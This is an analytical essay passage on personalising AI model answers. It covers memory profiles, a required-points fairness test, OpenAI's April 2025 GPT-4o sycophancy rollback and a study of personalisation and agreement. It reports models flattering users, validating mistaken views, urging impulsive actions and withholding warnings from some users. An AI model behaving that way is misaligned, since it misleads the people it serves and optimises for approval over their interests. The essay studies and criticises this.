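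ChatGPT's memories are a visible profile, since users can review and delete them. But the system writes nearly all of them, so users have to check notes they didn't make. Users can also easily approve an entry such as "prefers simple explanations" without realising that it will make the model leave out warnings. A settings page could help by showing answers to the same question with and without the entry.

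Kirk and colleagues expect explicit ratings to narrow what a person sees more than inferred traits would, because the ratings feed the person's existing tastes back to them. They expect inferred traits to cause more profiling and invasion of privacy.

A defender of hidden inference can point out that people do it all the time. For example, a pharmacist who notices a customer hesitate will choose simpler words without saying so. Gârbacea argues that the pooled default is also manipulation, because it homogenises. This uses the word "manipulation" too broadly, since nobody uses the default to influence any particular user, but refusing to personalise would still leave the default's hidden assumptions in place.

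However, the pharmacist can see whether the customer has understood, and has probably forgotten the hesitation by the next week. The objection is therefore weak against adapting one answer to the current message, but much stronger against inferences that the system keeps, because messages from a single bad night can then affect months of answers.

### When simpler wording becomes less information

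The fairness objection is that people who will use an answer for the same purpose should get the same information, and simplifying an answer often removes some of it. For example, a less fluent nurse might get no warning about misreading p-values. Models have given worse answers to less fluent users, so this worry is realistic.

One possible test is to decide what an answer must convey before knowing who asked. If a nurse asks what "p = 0.03" means in a trial report, the list might be:

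- If the drug did nothing, about 3 trials in 100 would show a difference at least this large.
- The figure isn't the probability that the drug doesn't work.
- The figure doesn't measure how much the drug helps patients.

Every version of an answer should make the same points with the same degree of certainty, so that readers of any version could make the same decisions. The words, order, examples, tone and length can vary. For example, a plain explanation of a p-value of 0.03 in a drug trial can make three points in 40 words: "If the drug did nothing, about 3 trials in 100 would still show a gap this big or bigger. That is not a 3% chance that the drug doesn't work. It also does not measure how much the drug helps."

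A developer could run the test by asking the same question with different user profiles and checking each answer against the list. TriAlign's training rewarded equal accuracy across groups on questions with one correct answer, but checking answers against a list would also catch missing warnings.

One objection is that some people want less information and should be able to get it. A child who heard the term in a video doesn't need a warning about drug trials. The test can allow for this if the list includes only what readers need to avoid a serious mistake in using the answer. The child's list would then be shorter because of how the answer will be used, rather than because the reader is a child. If the nurse asks for a single sentence, the model should give one, and it can still choose the sentence most likely to prevent a mistake.

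Deciding who should write the list is harder. As the Pell Grant example showed, a detail that most readers can skip may be decisive for a few. If the same sort of people who rated the default answers write the list, they will probably leave out the same details.

### What people choose and what helps them

Suppose a student revising for an exam keeps choosing short answers because they are quick to read and seem clear, and a system that learns from these choices makes every answer short. The student can soon recite that a p-value below 0.05 is "significant" but can't explain why, and the exam requires an explanation. The welfare objection is that people's current choices are an imperfect guide to what will serve them later, but a system trained on those choices will follow them anyway. The mistake is also hard to detect, because the student no longer sees long answers to choose from.

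OpenAI had a similar problem with approval in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several training changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

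The checks before release didn't stop the update. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company went with the users' positive feedback, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's hidden instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly contradicted the company's own Model Spec, which has a section against sycophancy.

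This case is better evidence about optimising for approval than about personalisation, because OpenAI pooled users' ratings and changed the default for everyone. OpenAI reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, offered more personalisation as part of the remedy, because "a single default can't capture every preference". More control would help people who dislike flattery, but a system that learned each person's style from their own thumbs-up ratings would learn to flatter those who enjoy it.

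OpenAI promised to block future releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even if test users like the model. In the first account, it had also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Both measures are relevant to the student, whose short answers would look like a success until the exam.

Distrusting people's choices also carries risks. A nurse who asks for short answers may be on a night shift with little time to read, and a developer who provides long ones for the nurse's own good is substituting the developer's judgement for the nurse's. The student's case is different because short answers defeat the student's own goal. A system could ask about that goal, point out when a longer explanation would serve it better, and let the student decide.

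There is also little evidence so far that personalisation makes people dependent. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, neither form of personalisation made people feel closer to the chatbot than the unpersonalised version did. When the chatbot suggested impossible uses for a household item, people in the personalised groups didn't accept significantly more of the suggestions than the others did. But the trial lasted only five days, and the researchers designed it to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones. It also tested conversations about relationships, where a student's habit of taking the short answer would not show up.

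### Warmth and independence of judgement

A model can become more supportive in tone without agreeing more with the user. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) measured supportiveness and agreement separately in nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kelley and Riedl gave each model the same question with and without a description of an invented user, whose age, education, intelligence and personality they chose at random. They didn't tell the models what to do with the description. GPT-4o-mini then compared the two answers.

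The table shows how often the answer written with the description had more of each quality. A figure of 50% means the description made no difference.

| Setting | Emotional validation | Hedging | Acceptance of the user's framing or position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 66% | 70% | 27% |
| Moral judgement | 64% | 68% | 51% |
| Debate | Not reported | Not reported | 70% |

Personalised advice was warmer and more hesitant, but it challenged the user's view of the problem more often. In the moral cases, where other people had judged the user to be at fault, the models validated the user's feelings more but were no more likely to excuse the user. In debates, they became more open to the user's position. Adding neutral text unrelated to the user had no such effect in the one model tested, while age, gender and similar facts alone produced it. On questions of fact, personalisation didn't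 systematically make the models give in to the user more often.

In longer debates of ten rounds, a Qwen model was no more likely to abandon its position when it was only given a description of its opponent, but it did so more often when the opponent's arguments drew on invented personal experience. It also became more likely to support what a user wanted at the moment over the user's stated long-term goal. Kelley and Riedl treat this as sycophancy, but some of the concessions may have been justified, because an argument from experience can contain a good reason to change one's mind.

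The study shows that a model given personal information may change more than its tone. It doesn't measure what happens when a real nurse asks for plain words, because the users and the judge were both language models and the descriptions contained traits instead of style preferences. If the nurse writes, "So there's a 97% chance that the drug works?", a good personalised answer can be kind about the mistake but still has to correct it. Kelley and Riedl add that people may hear warmth and hedging as agreement even when the text contradicts them, so the correction also has to be easy to notice.

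### Who sets the limits

Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of limits on personalisation. The outermost tier is the law, which forbids personalising a model to produce child abuse material or incite genocide. Within the law, each company or developer community sets its own limits, so one might allow political jokes that another forbids. Users decide everything else, within both sets of limits.

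The proposal could give users complete freedom over reading complexity, style and what the model remembers, because these choices make a model more useful and pose few risks to others. The team's earlier version, *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023), classed length, formality and technicality as "preference personalisation", separate from adapting to users' values or storing knowledge about them. In practice the categories overlap, because a system needs some knowledge of the user to infer how technical an answer should be.

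The argument for freedom is convincing when the nurse chooses a reading level, but it doesn't support a system that chooses one for the nurse, because then the nurse hasn't exercised any freedom. Kirk and colleagues are careful not to claim that personalisation, especially from inferred signals, gives people what they would endorse on reflection. The risks to others also aren't always small, since patients may suffer if a nurse misreads a trial report.

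Gârbacea sorts behaviours by what changes instead of by who sets the rule. Style is open to personalisation, while accuracy and safety information must stay the same for everyone. A middle group, which includes sensitive topics, emotionally charged situations and vulnerable people, needs safeguards. Changing the reading level might therefore need no safeguards for a statistician but some for a child. The missing warning about p-values is hard to place in this scheme because leaving it out can look like adjusting to the reader's expertise when it actually removes safety information. A list of required points would settle such cases one at a time.

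Jin and colleagues suggest judging each use of implicit personalisation by whether it does more good than harm (for whom and over what period), whether it breaks any law, and whether people have given informed consent.

Akbulut and colleagues challenge the evidence behind such limits. They cite the 2024 proposal among works that assume personalisation has strong psychological effects, and argue that researchers should test such assumptions before developers base safeguards on them. That is reasonable for safeguards against dependence and emotional closeness. But the case for visible profiles and equal information doesn't rely on those effects, because a wrong profile entry or a missing warning can mislead someone who isn't attached to a chatbot.

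### Conditions for personalising style

These arguments support letting people set length, tone and reading level, and letting a model adapt a single answer to the message it answers. They also support stricter conditions for anything a system infers and keeps. Users should be able to see, correct and delete this information, and the system should record the preferred style without the personal trait behind it. Before release, developers should compare answers with and without a profile to check whether the profile makes the model omit information or agree with users' mistakes. Users' approval should not be the only evidence of success.

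People still disagree about whether a system should ask before inferring preferences or let users switch the inference off later. Asking first respects people who would refuse, and the GDPR may require it for sensitive inferences. But if inference stays off until users turn it on, a nurse who never opens the settings page would keep getting answers written for someone else. In the PRISM-X survey, people more readily accepted a system learning from their own instructions than from their past conversations. This favours asking first, though most didn't reject learning from conversations.

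There is also no agreement on who should decide what must stay constant. The three tiers leave much of this to companies, subject to the law. Gârbacea wants open deliberation, independent audits and a right for users to have the system's behaviour explained. Companies can act faster and know their products better, but they profit when users like the answers, as users did in OpenAI's test of the GPT-4o update.

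The hardest disagreement is over how far a system may go against a user's preference for the user's own good. An adult student who is told that short answers won't be enough for the exam can still choose them. A child may be unable to judge that trade-off, so a parent or teacher might reasonably set a minimum depth, but the answers would then reflect someone else's idea of what the child needs.
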